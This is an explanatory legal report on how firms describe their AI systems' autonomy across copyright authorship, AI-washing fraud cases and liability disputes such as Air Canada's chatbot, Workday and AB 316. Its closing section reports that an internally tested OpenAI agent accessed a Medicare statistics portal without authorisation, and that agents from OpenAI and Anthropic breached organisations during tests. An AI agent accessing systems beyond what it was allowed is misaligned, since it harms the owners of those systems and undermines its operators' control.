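India has a rule very similar to section 9(3), although Mondaq describes that section as absent from every other country's copyright law. Under section 2(d)(vi) of India's Copyright Act, the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". In August 2026, India's Copyright Office applied this rule to *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the picture at the centre of Thaler's American copyright case. Thyagarajan (2026) reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that Thaler had named DABUS, the system from his patent applications, as the author and himself as the owner.

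Thaler said he had trained DABUS on his own photographs, selected thesaurus entries and English sentences, and that it had then made the picture without a text prompt or any human intervention. He also compared DABUS to companies and Hindu idols, which Indian law can treat as legal persons. The Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, rejected the comparison. He wrote that "autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work" and held that Thaler had caused the work to be created, because Thaler had designed the system, chosen the training method and supplied the inputs.

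Pandit also said that AI-generated work could be original enough for copyright. The office rejected the application only after Thaler refused to correct the author's name, so he could probably have registered the picture by naming himself as the author, without withdrawing his account of how DABUS made it. In the United States, the picture got no copyright because of that same account.

The decision is hard to reconcile with an originality test based on a person's creative choices. Thaler chose the training material, but by his own account he did not choose how this picture would look. Pandit wrote that the law recognises the "mastermind" behind a work, a view that makes control over the whole process more important than control over the result. If an Indian court adopted that view, someone who built and trained an image generator could have a stronger claim than someone who spent a day refining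 prompts for it. The two might then dispute which of them caused the picture.

India's copyright office has changed its position on naming an AI system as an author. In 2020 it registered *Suryast*, the Van Gogh-style picture that the American office later refused, with an AI system called RAGHAV as co-author. It then sent the human applicant a notice withdrawing the registration.

Since January 2023, Article 33 of Ukraine's copyright law has granted a right, separate from copyright, in "non-original" objects that a computer program generates without a person's direct participation. The object need not be original, but it must differ from similar ones that already exist. The right lasts 25 years and belongs to whoever owns the program or has a licence to use it, so an ordinary subscriber to an image generator could qualify. The right does not include an author's personal rights, such as the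 right to be named on a work.

The same law excludes works that people create with computer technology, because these can have ordinary copyright. A Ukrainian user who says "I directed every detail" is therefore claiming a longer and stronger right, but has to prove a creative contribution. A user who says "The program did it" is claiming a weaker right that requires no creativity. The second statement is also easier to make about a picture produced from a one-sentence prompt, and would usually be accurate.

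### Visible human choices in the European Union

EU law protects a work only if it reflects its author's personality through free and creative choices. In *Painer* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice explained that a portrait photographer can make such choices in the background, pose and lighting, then in the framing and angle, and finally in how to develop the print. A person could make similar choices with an AI system, so using one does not rule out copyright, but a firm would rule it out by saying that no person made any choices.

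In December 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on two disputes over furniture, *Mio* and *konektra*. It held that judges must find the creative choices in the form of the object itself. They may consider the designer's intentions and process, but this evidence is neither necessary nor decisive. The ruling did not concern AI, but it suggests that a long prompt log would be less useful in Europe than in China. The log could show that a user asked for a low sun on the left, but the user would still need to point to that sun in the picture, along with enough other creative choices visible there.

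In October 2023, the Municipal Court in Prague decided one of Europe's first cases on an AI-generated picture. The claimant had asked the image generator DALL-E to show two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting, such as a law office in Prague, with only their hands visible. A law firm copied the picture onto its website. The claimant sued as the picture's author, but his only evidence that he had written the prompt was his own statement.

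The court dismissed the claim because he had not proved that he created the picture. It also said that the picture was not a work of authorship, since no natural person had created it, and that the prompt was at most a theme or idea. Because his evidence was weak, the ruling is a poor guide to whether a well-documented claim could succeed. His prompt was also short, specifying the hands and the setting but little about angle, light, colour or arrangement, which are the kinds of choices that counted in *Painer*.

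In February 2026, the Local Court of Munich in Germany ruled on three logos that the claimant had generated with AI and the defendant had copied. The court accepted that a person can own the copyright in AI output if their creative influence is strong enough to shape the result and a judge can recognise it there. It rejected the claim because the claimant's instructions were too general and the software had made the design decisions. The time and effort spent on prompting made no difference.

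The Munich standard is closer to the Chinese one than the results suggest. Both courts allow for authorship through prompting and examine what the person chose. But the Beijing court accepted Li's choices of subject, mood and composition as enough, even though the software drew everything else. The Munich court expected the person's decisions to dominate the design. A German court applying that standard might well have refused to protect Li's picture.

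### The same illustration in four countries

Suppose a designer at Larkmoor, the imaginary drug firm, uses an image generator to illustrate how LM-5 attaches to its target. She writes a detailed prompt, revises it five times and chooses one of the results. Larkmoor could say she directed the picture. It could also say the system composed it without any human choices, which would overstate the system's autonomy but might suit an advertisement for the firm's technology.

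| Country | "Our designer directed it" | "The system made it without human choices" |
|---|---|---|
| China | Probably copyright, if records show her prompts, settings and revisions | No copyright |
| United Kingdom | Ordinary copyright, if the picture is her own intellectual creation | Possibly 50 years of copyright for whoever made the arrangements |
| Ukraine | Ordinary copyright, if her contribution was creative | A special right for 25 years |
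| Germany | Copyright only if her choices visibly shaped the design | No copyright |

The first description is better for Larkmoor in China and Germany. In Ukraine, the second is safer if the company kept no records, although it would give up decades of protection. In Britain, Larkmoor has little reason to choose early, because there is no copyright register and it would not have to tell any official how the picture was made before suing. By then, its lawyers would know which description the evidence supported and which one a judge was more likely to accept.

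If the picture appeared in all four countries, it would be risky for Larkmoor to describe how it was made differently in each. A company accused of copying the picture in China could cite the advertisement in which Larkmoor said that nobody had chosen how it looked. The designer's saved prompts would be Larkmoor's best rebuttal, but in Ukraine the same prompts could defeat a claim to the special right by showing that a person had taken part.

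## What happens to firms that exaggerate autonomy to investors and customers?

In the United States, a firm that raises money by claiming its product works without people can face a fraud case if people are doing most of the work. The consequences have ranged from an order with no fine to criminal charges that could send a founder to prison. Firms that made vaguer claims have often received little or no penalty.

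### Why a firm might hide its workers

Suppose a company charges restaurants 40 cents for each order its system takes, and pays an overseas worker 30 cents to type the order in. After wages, the company keeps $100,000 per million orders. If software did the typing, the company would keep close to $400,000 and could serve ten times as many restaurants without hiring more typists. An investor would pay far more for the automated business, although a driver ordering a burger might notice no difference. Restaurants might also pay more for software they expect to keep improving than for a call centre.

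AI washing means misleading investors or customers about whether or how well a product uses AI. This includes claiming that a system works alone when people are helping it.

### What the law forbids

American regulators have used existing law to deal with AI washing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) traces the recent cases to older ones about other technologies. Theranos claimed that its own device could run many blood tests, but processed most samples on other companies' machines. Nikola's promotional video seemed to show a truck driving under its own power, but the truck was rolling downhill.

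The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can use two main rules against exaggerated claims of autonomy. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act forbids obtaining money from a sale of securities through an untrue statement of a material fact, or through a statement that misleads because it omits such a fact. Carelessness is enough to break this rule. Rule 10b-5, which private investors can also use, requires an intention to deceive or deliberate recklessness.

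A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell. The number of people needed to run a drive-through ordering system is probably material. An honest forecast that turns out wrong is usually not fraud.

Advertising law protects customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice, and it doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

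### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took drive-through orders. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, the company claimed that the system eliminated human order taking. It also told investors that the system had "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes the version that Presto built itself. Software turned the driver's speech into text. Workers outside the restaurant, mainly in the Philippines and India, read the text and entered every order, and the software converted the confirmation back into speech. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed workers to enter about 70% of orders.

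Presto's published rates measured the share of orders that went through without help from the restaurant's own staff, including orders that a worker in the Philippines had typed in entirely. Presto also had not adequately disclosed that the rates at its largest customer were achieved with another company's technology.

Several executives had seen the problem. In January 2023 one of them objected that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95% to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto had raised about $55.5 million from private investors in September 2022, and it raised another $9.5 million in May 2023. To show that the workers' role was material to investors, the SEC cited a stock analyst who had not known how many orders the workers handled and would have considered that number in rating the shares.

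Presto corrected its account only after learning that the SEC was investigating. In November 2023 it disclosed that more than 70% of orders needed a worker. A month later it explained that this figure came from the few restaurants testing the newer version, and that at most of the others every order needed a worker.

In January 2025 Presto accepted an order to stop violating the law, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC considered the company's finances and cooperation and imposed no fine. By then Nasdaq had delisted Presto's shares. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that a group of investors had bought the company's assets the month before, added $18 million and kept Presto Voice going. The order therefore did little to deter another firm in Presto's position, although the investigation produced an accurate account.

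### Nate's one-tap checkout

The case against Albert Saniger is more serious, though he has pleaded not guilty and no court has ruled on the allegations. Saniger founded Nate, whose shopping app let a user buy a pair of shoes from any online shop with one tap. The app was supposed to choose the size, enter the address and pay.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger told investors Nate could make purchases "without human intervention", except in unusual cases. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the screen showing the rate and told employees the rate was a trade secret.

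In its parallel civil complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that he told one investor the rate was above 90%. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, adds that he allegedly had engineers standing by during demonstrations to complete the test purchases. According to Quinn Emanuel's summary of the charges, investors' orders also received priority so that the service would seem smooth. If so, testing the app before investing would not have shown an investor how it worked.

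Prosecutors put the money raised at more than $40 million, and the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) puts it at more than $42 million. Each of the two criminal charges carries up to 20 years in prison. The SEC wants Saniger to give up his gains, pay penalties and be banned from running public companies. The criminal court had scheduled a status conference for November 5, 2026, and no verdict appears to have been reported by early December.

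Quinn Emanuel calls this the first case over AI claims to head towards trial instead of a settlement. If so, it would be the first test in court of what the law covers. But the alleged facts are so extreme that a conviction would leave many ordinary cases undecided. For example, it would not settle whether a firm commits fraud by claiming 90% automation when its own figures range from 70% to 90% depending on what counts as help.

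### Smaller penalties and other kinds of AI washing

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000 to settle charges that they had advertised AI abilities they did not have. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising-technology firm, was sentenced to a year and a day in prison after the government accused him of inventing results for its AI fraud detector.

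Many cases against AI companies have little to do with autonomy. In April 2026 prosecutors charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold an AI education platform. Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) reports that they allegedly lied about the company's finances. In August the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) announced settled charges over a start-up's projected revenue, valuation and customer demand.

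The FTC has been more active; DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen AI-washing cases since 2024, and seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses. In one case, Air AI allegedly misled small firms about how much they could earn and whether they could get refunds. According to CFO Dive, the settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the operators will pay only $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest.

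Private investors also filed 17 class actions related to AI in 2025, up from seven in 2023, according to *AI-washing moves from hype to liability* (Ram). These made up about 8% of all American securities class actions that year, according to Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that a significant majority of the 51 suits filed over five years alleged that companies had overstated or misrepresented their AI's capabilities. *Operational AI Washing* (King, Coleman and Janvier, 2026) explains that these suits have relied on companies' specific, checkable claims about software performance and automation.

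Filing a suit is much easier than winning one. Shares in the health-technology company Tempus fell about 19% in May 2025 after a short-seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, questioned its AI and its accounts. *AI Washing*, an article on company directors' liability, reports that the lead plaintiff dropped the resulting suit five months later. He lacked the detailed evidence of fraud that federal law requires investors to set out before they can demand a company's internal documents.

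All these cases are American, so they are no guide to how strictly regulators elsewhere treat the same claims.

### Tesla's two descriptions of one system

On the standard scale carmakers use for driving automation, a Level 2 car can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. In December 2020 Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its "Full Self-Driving" system would stay at Level 2 even after full release, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). Tesla also could not say whether it would reach Level 5, full automation, by the end of the year, according to a DMV memo described in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021).

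From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced in December 2025 that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were misleading. Tesla had argued that the department had known about them since 2014 and 2016, as Electrek (2026) reports. An administrative judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV decided not to suspend the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid suspension of its sales licence. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", and it then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026 the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV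 Suspension* (2026) confirmed that the department would suspend neither licence.

Tesla has sued to overturn the finding, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. No decision appears to have been published by early December 2026. Tesla had already used the disputed names for years, and it avoided a suspension by changing them.

Investors had less success against Tesla than the DMV did. Two weeks before the DMV's decision, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of their suit in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had called the technology "capable of zero intervention drives". The judges held that this did not mean the cars had reached full autonomy, since Musk had also said that he still had to intervene. They treated at least half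 of his disputed predictions about timing as opinions, and the investors had not shown that he disbelieved them. Tesla's warnings that development might be slow also counted in its favour.

The two results are compatible because the DMV had to show that product names misled buyers, while the investors had to allege specific facts showing that other statements were false and that Musk knew it or was deliberately reckless. The investors relied on Tesla's letters to the DMV, but the judges thought the letters proved little because they concerned a single feature for city streets and came after some of Musk's statements.

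Car buyers have had trouble suing Tesla as a group. In October 2026, the Ninth Circuit decertified their class action because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

The lower level has also been useful to Tesla. In comments to California's transport regulator, Tesla (2025) stressed that its supervised system "does not make a vehicle autonomous" and argued that ride services using such systems should therefore not have to carry extra insurance. Electrek reports that in a filing four months later, Tesla again acknowledged that its ride service used a Level 2 system, but argued that it should be free to market the service with words such as "driverless" and "Robotaxi". Those words suggest a more advanced product than the technical label Tesla had used to argue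 for lighter rules.

### Why few people sue over understated autonomy

None of these cases punished a firm for understating its system's autonomy. Other cases may have, but they are probably rare, because investors usually sue after a share price falls. If Presto had revealed that software was secretly doing its human order takers' work, its share price would probably have risen. Investors who had sold before the news could sue, since the law protects sellers as well as buyers, but companies seldom want to make their own shares look less valuable.

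Customers, too, seldom lose money when a product needs less human help than they thought. The main exception is customers who pay for human work, such as a hand-painted portrait or a consultation with a therapist. A seller who secretly used AI for these could be guilty of deceptive advertising.

Investors could also lose money if a firm's value depended on a person having made its product. Suppose Larkmoor, the imaginary drug firm, raised $50 million after telling investors that its chemists had invented LM-5. If a court later cancelled the patent after finding that the system had designed the molecule alone, the investors could argue that Larkmoor had misled them by understating the system's autonomy. Their claim would be separate from any penalty for a false statement to the patent office.

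Firms were under pressure to overstate autonomy before the rulings on AI inventorship and authorship, which added an opposing pressure to emphasise what people did. Tesla was using both of its disputed names by 2016, two years before Stephen Thaler filed his first patent applications for DABUS. Saniger allegedly began misleading investors in spring 2019, before any patent office had refused Thaler's applications.

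Securities and advertising law penalise Larkmoor for saying that its system worked alone only if the statement is false or misleading. But if the statement is true, it could lead to the company losing its rights in LM-5 under patent law.

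## Can a firm avoid liability by saying the AI acted on its own?

Suppose Larkmoor patents LM-5 by showing that a chemist conceived the molecule and used the AI system as a tool. Years later the drug damages a patient's liver, and Larkmoor tells the court that the system chose the molecule on its own, in a way nobody at the company could have predicted. If both accounts succeeded, Larkmoor would keep the patent and avoid liability for the injury.

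Firms have had little success with this argument in civil courts. Courts have mostly held firms liable because they offered the system to the public, regardless of how it produced its output. One judge even treated a system's independence as a reason to let a lawsuit proceed. The argument may work better in criminal law, where prosecutors often have to prove that a person or company intended the act or knew about it.

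### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 to attend a grandmother's funeral. A chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that passengers could pay the full fare and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline required them to apply before they flew. Moffatt asked for the difference, about 880 Canadian dollars, and the airline refused.

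The case went to the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the key passage of the decision. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but had not explained why. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" because it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

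Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot, not me*, this meant that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt lost money by relying on it. The airline had to pay $812.02, including tribunal fees.

In *Moffatt*, the tribunal used the words "separate legal entity" to summarize the airline's barely developed argument about its chatbot. An employee represented the airline, and apparently neither side offered evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it. Yet people often cite the case as the one in which a company blamed its chatbot. *AB 316* (2025), a legislative analysis by the California Senate Rules Committee, for example, quotes a news report that attributes the tribunal's words to the airline.

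The decision doesn't bind other courts, so it is weak evidence of how a better-prepared defence would do. But treating the chatbot as separate from the airline probably wouldn't help even a better defence, because Air Canada would normally have been liable if a human agent at its call centre had given Moffatt the same wrong answer.

### Delegating decisions to Workday

Workday sells software that companies use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), the rejections often came within minutes, frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination but did not sue the employers.

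Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions. This is the opposite of saying that the AI acted on its own. The argument suited Workday because federal discrimination law mainly covers employers, employment agencies and their agents, meaning people or companies that act on an employer's behalf. Mobley argued that Workday itself was the agent, so he did not have to show that its software was one.

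In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Derek Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency but let him proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent. She found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that this finding depended heavily on how automated the software was and how much authority it had over decisions. Lin wrote that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Supplying a spreadsheet would not make a company an agent, because a spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to reject.

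This gives a vendor a reason to understate its system's autonomy. If Workday's software only sorted applications by criteria each employer had chosen, the employers would be the obvious defendants. If it recommended and rejected people by its own criteria, Workday looks more like a recruitment firm the employers had hired. A vendor that advertises hiring with almost no human effort therefore helps the plaintiff in a case like Mobley's.

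No court has decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025, Lin preliminarily allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. On June 22, 2026, she dismissed part of an amended complaint but kept the claims under California's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the screening tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) described vendor liability as still undecided in July, and no final ruling appears to have followed by early December.

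### False statements by chatbots

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on the social network X and answers users in public. In August 2025 it posted a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. It listed Campact, a campaigning group, as getting a large share of its income from the federal government. Campact said it received no state money, directly or indirectly.

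In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. xAI had a chance to respond but offered nothing to show that the claim was true. LG Hamburg (2025) briefly explains why it made no difference that an AI had written the post. Readers would still take it as a statement of fact, especially as Grok described its answers as based on facts. And xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on an account it ran.

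A Munich court examined the question in more depth in May 2026. People who searched Google for a publishing company together with the German word for "scam", which the search box suggested, saw an AI-written summary that began with "Yes" and described the company's supposedly dishonest practices. The system had apparently confused the publisher and its subsidiary with unrelated businesses, and none of the linked pages connected them.

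Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information automatically, so it should be liable only after someone reported an obvious violation. German courts do treat ordinary search results this way. In its judgment, LG München I (2026) held that the summaries were Google's own statements, for three reasons:

- The system had written an answer in its own words and structure, and had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
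- Only Google could influence the system and its algorithms, and it could have compared the summary with the sources.
- If Google were not responsible, the publishers might have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the false claims.

Google also said that users know they have to check what an AI writes. The judges answered that whoever makes a statement is not excused just because readers can check it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every one.

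In the Munich ruling, the system's autonomy counted against its operator, because the further the summary departed from its sources, the less Google could say that it was merely passing on what others had written. However, both German decisions were preliminary and concerned only orders to stop, which a court can make without finding the firm at fault. They don't show that xAI or Google would have owed damages.

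Fault did matter in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), an American case that OpenAI won. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for the company because its warnings about errors made it unreasonable to take the answer as fact, and because Walters had not shown negligence or any loss. OpenAI won by pointing to precautions its people had taken, and did not need to say that ChatGPT had acted alone.

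### California bars the defence

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred firms from avoiding liability this way. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, which the legislature passed as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to companies that train, adapt or use a model.

The legislature acted mainly as a precaution. The Senate analysis found no case in which such a defence had succeeded, and it cited only one attempt, *Moffatt*. One of the bill's sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, argued that people should not have to wait decades while technology companies tested the defence in court.

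Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, agreed with the aim but feared that courts would exclude any evidence about what an AI system had done. The Senate then added a list of what a defendant may still argue. If a patient sued Larkmoor over liver damage from LM-5, the allowed and barred arguments would be roughly as follows.

| What Larkmoor might argue | Allowed under AB 316? |
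|---|---|
| The system chose the molecule by itself, so the company is not responsible | No |
| Another medicine caused the damage | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Careful testing could not have revealed the danger | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The doctor prescribed three times the recommended dose | Yes, as evidence of someone else's fault |

The law firm Baker Botts (2026) describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". The patient would still have to prove the usual elements of a claim, such as carelessness, so the prohibition does not make a firm liable for everything its system does.

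The exception for foreseeability still lets Larkmoor argue that "nobody could have foreseen what the system would do", even though this can describe the same event as "the system did it by itself". But the trial would then focus on Larkmoor's conduct. Larkmoor would have to explain what it tested, what it knew about the system's past errors and why it went ahead, and the patient could dispute each point. A firm that did no testing would gain little from arguing that the result was unforeseeable.

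### Who makes an infringing copy?

A similar problem arises in copyright law. Suppose the designer who illustrated LM-5 asks an image generator for a cheerful cartoon molecule, and the result looks very much like a film studio's character. A person can infringe copyright without meaning to, so it matters whether the designer or the company that runs the generator made the copy.

American courts apply the volitional conduct test, under which someone directly infringes copyright only if their own act caused the copying. The test began with *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a case about an internet provider whose computers automatically stored and passed on messages containing Church of Scientology texts. The judge held that direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when someone merely owns a system that others use to copy.

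In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let customers record television programmes on its servers. A federal appeals court held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy, just as a customer does at a shop with self-service photocopiers. The customer would not be the one making the copy if they asked an employee, who then chose to run the machine. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), which concerned a property website's use of photographs of houses, the court held that a provider can infringe directly if it selects the material, instigates the copying, or exercises control beyond the general running of its site.

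An AI company would like its image generator to be compared to a photocopier, since the user types the prompt and presses the button. When Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, they instead called its service a "virtual vending machine". A vending machine customer also presses a button, but the company chooses what the machine contains.

Neither comparison fits every case. A photocopier copies only the page the customer puts on the glass, while an image generator can produce a character the user neither named nor had in mind. But Midjourney doesn't keep a stock of finished pictures, and a user who wants a particular character usually has to ask for it.

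In November 2025, the same Munich court that ruled on Google's summaries decided *GEMA v. OpenAI*, in which a German music rights society complained that ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics almost word for word. OpenAI said the users who entered the prompts were responsible for the output. The court held OpenAI responsible instead, because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the models. German law has no volitional conduct test, but the court's reasoning resembles the vending machine argument.

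Even if an American court decided that the provider had not made the copy, the provider could still be liable for helping the user to infringe, for example by encouraging people to generate famous characters. The user may be liable too. If Larkmoor puts the cartoon molecule on its website, it makes and displays a new copy of a picture it has seen, and it cannot say that the generator decided to publish it.

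### Too little control to be an author, enough to infringe

The U.S. Copyright Office says that a person who only types prompts does not control the expression enough to be its author. It may seem unfair if the same person can be liable when a picture she makes this way infringes, since she owns no copyright in it.

The two results are often compatible because authorship and infringement have different tests. An author has to supply original expression, while an infringer only has to cause the copying of someone else's. A person who photocopies a novel, for example, infringes its copyright without becoming the author of anything. The same distinction applies when the Copyright Office compares a user to someone commissioning a painting. A customer who orders a portrait of a famous cartoon character is not the portrait's author, but the studio that owns the character could still accuse the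 customer of inducing the infringement.

This answer works well when the user asks for the protected work, and badly when she does not.

| What the user does | Is she the author of the result? | Did she cause the copying? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for "a cheerful cartoon animal" and happens to get a protected character | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Asks for the character by name | Probably not | Probably |
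| Uploads a film still and asks for a poster in the same style | Not of anything taken from the film | Almost certainly |
| Uploads her own drawing and asks for colour | Yes, of whatever remains visible of the drawing | No, unless the system adds someone else's work |

In the top row, the user can fairly object that the authorities treat her inconsistently. If the system chose the animal's face, ears and clothes when deciding authorship, it is hard to say that she chose them when deciding infringement. A court could reply that infringement needs no intention and that her click started the process. But the provider's decision to run the service also started the process, so "volition" would then mean very little. The better answer is that she did not directly infringe by generating the picture, though she might by publishing it.

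The photocopier comparison also has a limit that favours users. Someone at a photocopier selects the exact expression that comes out. A user who types a character's name selects it almost as precisely, because the name refers to a definite existing design, whereas "Renaissance" refers to no particular picture. A few words can therefore give a user a lot of control over whether a system copies something, but very little over what a new picture looks like.

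The two tests conflict for a firm that wants to own the output. If Larkmoor claims that its designer determined every visible detail of the illustration, it cannot easily blame the software for the resemblance to the studio's character, and blaming the software would weaken its claim to copyright. It could still claim some parts and disown others, and its records might support that. An AI company is in an easier position. Midjourney does not need to be the author of the pictures to sell subscriptions, so it can say that its users are in control both when they want to own their pictures and when a studio sues.

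### Why the rules on authorship leave liability open

Stephen Thaler's cases established that an AI system cannot be an inventor or author in most countries. They did not establish that a human controlled everything the system produced, or that a particular human has to pay for any harm it caused. A court can leave a picture without an owner by refusing to name an author, but courts are less willing to leave an injured person with no one to sue, as the Munich judges' worry about a gap in protection shows.

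Suppose a firm's AI system writes a report without any human contribution, and the report falsely accuses a competitor of faking its trial results. The firm has no copyright in the text. But if the firm publishes the report, the competitor can still sue, because a firm can be liable for publishing a false accusation it didn't write.

Mukherjee and Chang believe that human and machine contributions are often impossible to separate. For harms whose cause nobody can trace, they propose holding the enterprise liable without proof of fault, or compensating victims through a sector-wide scheme. A firm's claim that its AI acted on its own would then not affect who pays. But careful firms would have to pay for harms they could not have prevented, unless the rules gave them credit for precautions.

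A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, for example by owning property or being sued. Companies are legal persons but cannot be inventors under American patent law, so making an AI system a legal person would not by itself make it an inventor. Legal personhood also would not automatically free the firm that uses the system from liability, since employees are legal persons and their employers still have to pay for much of the harm they carelessly cause at work.

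Personhood could still help a firm avoid paying if lawmakers also made the AI system the only defendant. A system with no money could not compensate anybody. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission consider a status of "electronic persons" for some robots. Mukherjee and Chang mention this idea as one proposed response to fully autonomous machines. The California Senate analysis quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns that those who profit from developing AI might use such ideas to escape liability.

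Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. These laws prevent a firm from arguing that its system is a separate person that the victim should sue instead. They don't determine who is liable, so a firm in Idaho could accept that its system isn't a person and still deny that it had been careless with it.

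### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

A recent case in Australia shows how a company and a government describe responsibility when an AI agent does something nobody asked for. On June 19, 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

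OpenAI had documented the incident by August 12. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days later.

OpenAI told Information Age that its models had taken "actions we did not intend" (*Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026). In its public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company wrote that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and said "We are sorry". It also admitted that it should have handled its response better. To "take accountability", it proposed, among other things, to help Australia develop ways to identify and disclose such incidents.

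OpenAI thus attributed the actions to the models but apologised for them itself. It did not suggest that anyone else was responsible. But "accountability" in the apology means cooperation, and OpenAI did not answer when Information Age asked whether it thought it had broken the law. A firm can accept responsibility in this sense while denying the intent that a prosecutor would have to prove.

The Australian government directed its criticism at the company. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and said there would "obviously be legal consequences", although his deputy described the breach as relatively minor. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that, after the apology, Albanese said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach came to light. The government set up a taskforce to consider law enforcement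 and new legislation. No charges appear to have followed by early December.

Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. For an offence such as unauthorised access to restricted data, a prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the required intention or knowledge. Hattie thought this would be very difficult when the agent had acted in ways its operator neither directed nor foresaw. If a human employee had broken into the portal, at least that person would have had a guilty mind. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* had described liability for such intrusions as unsettled in August, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic breached other organisations during tests.

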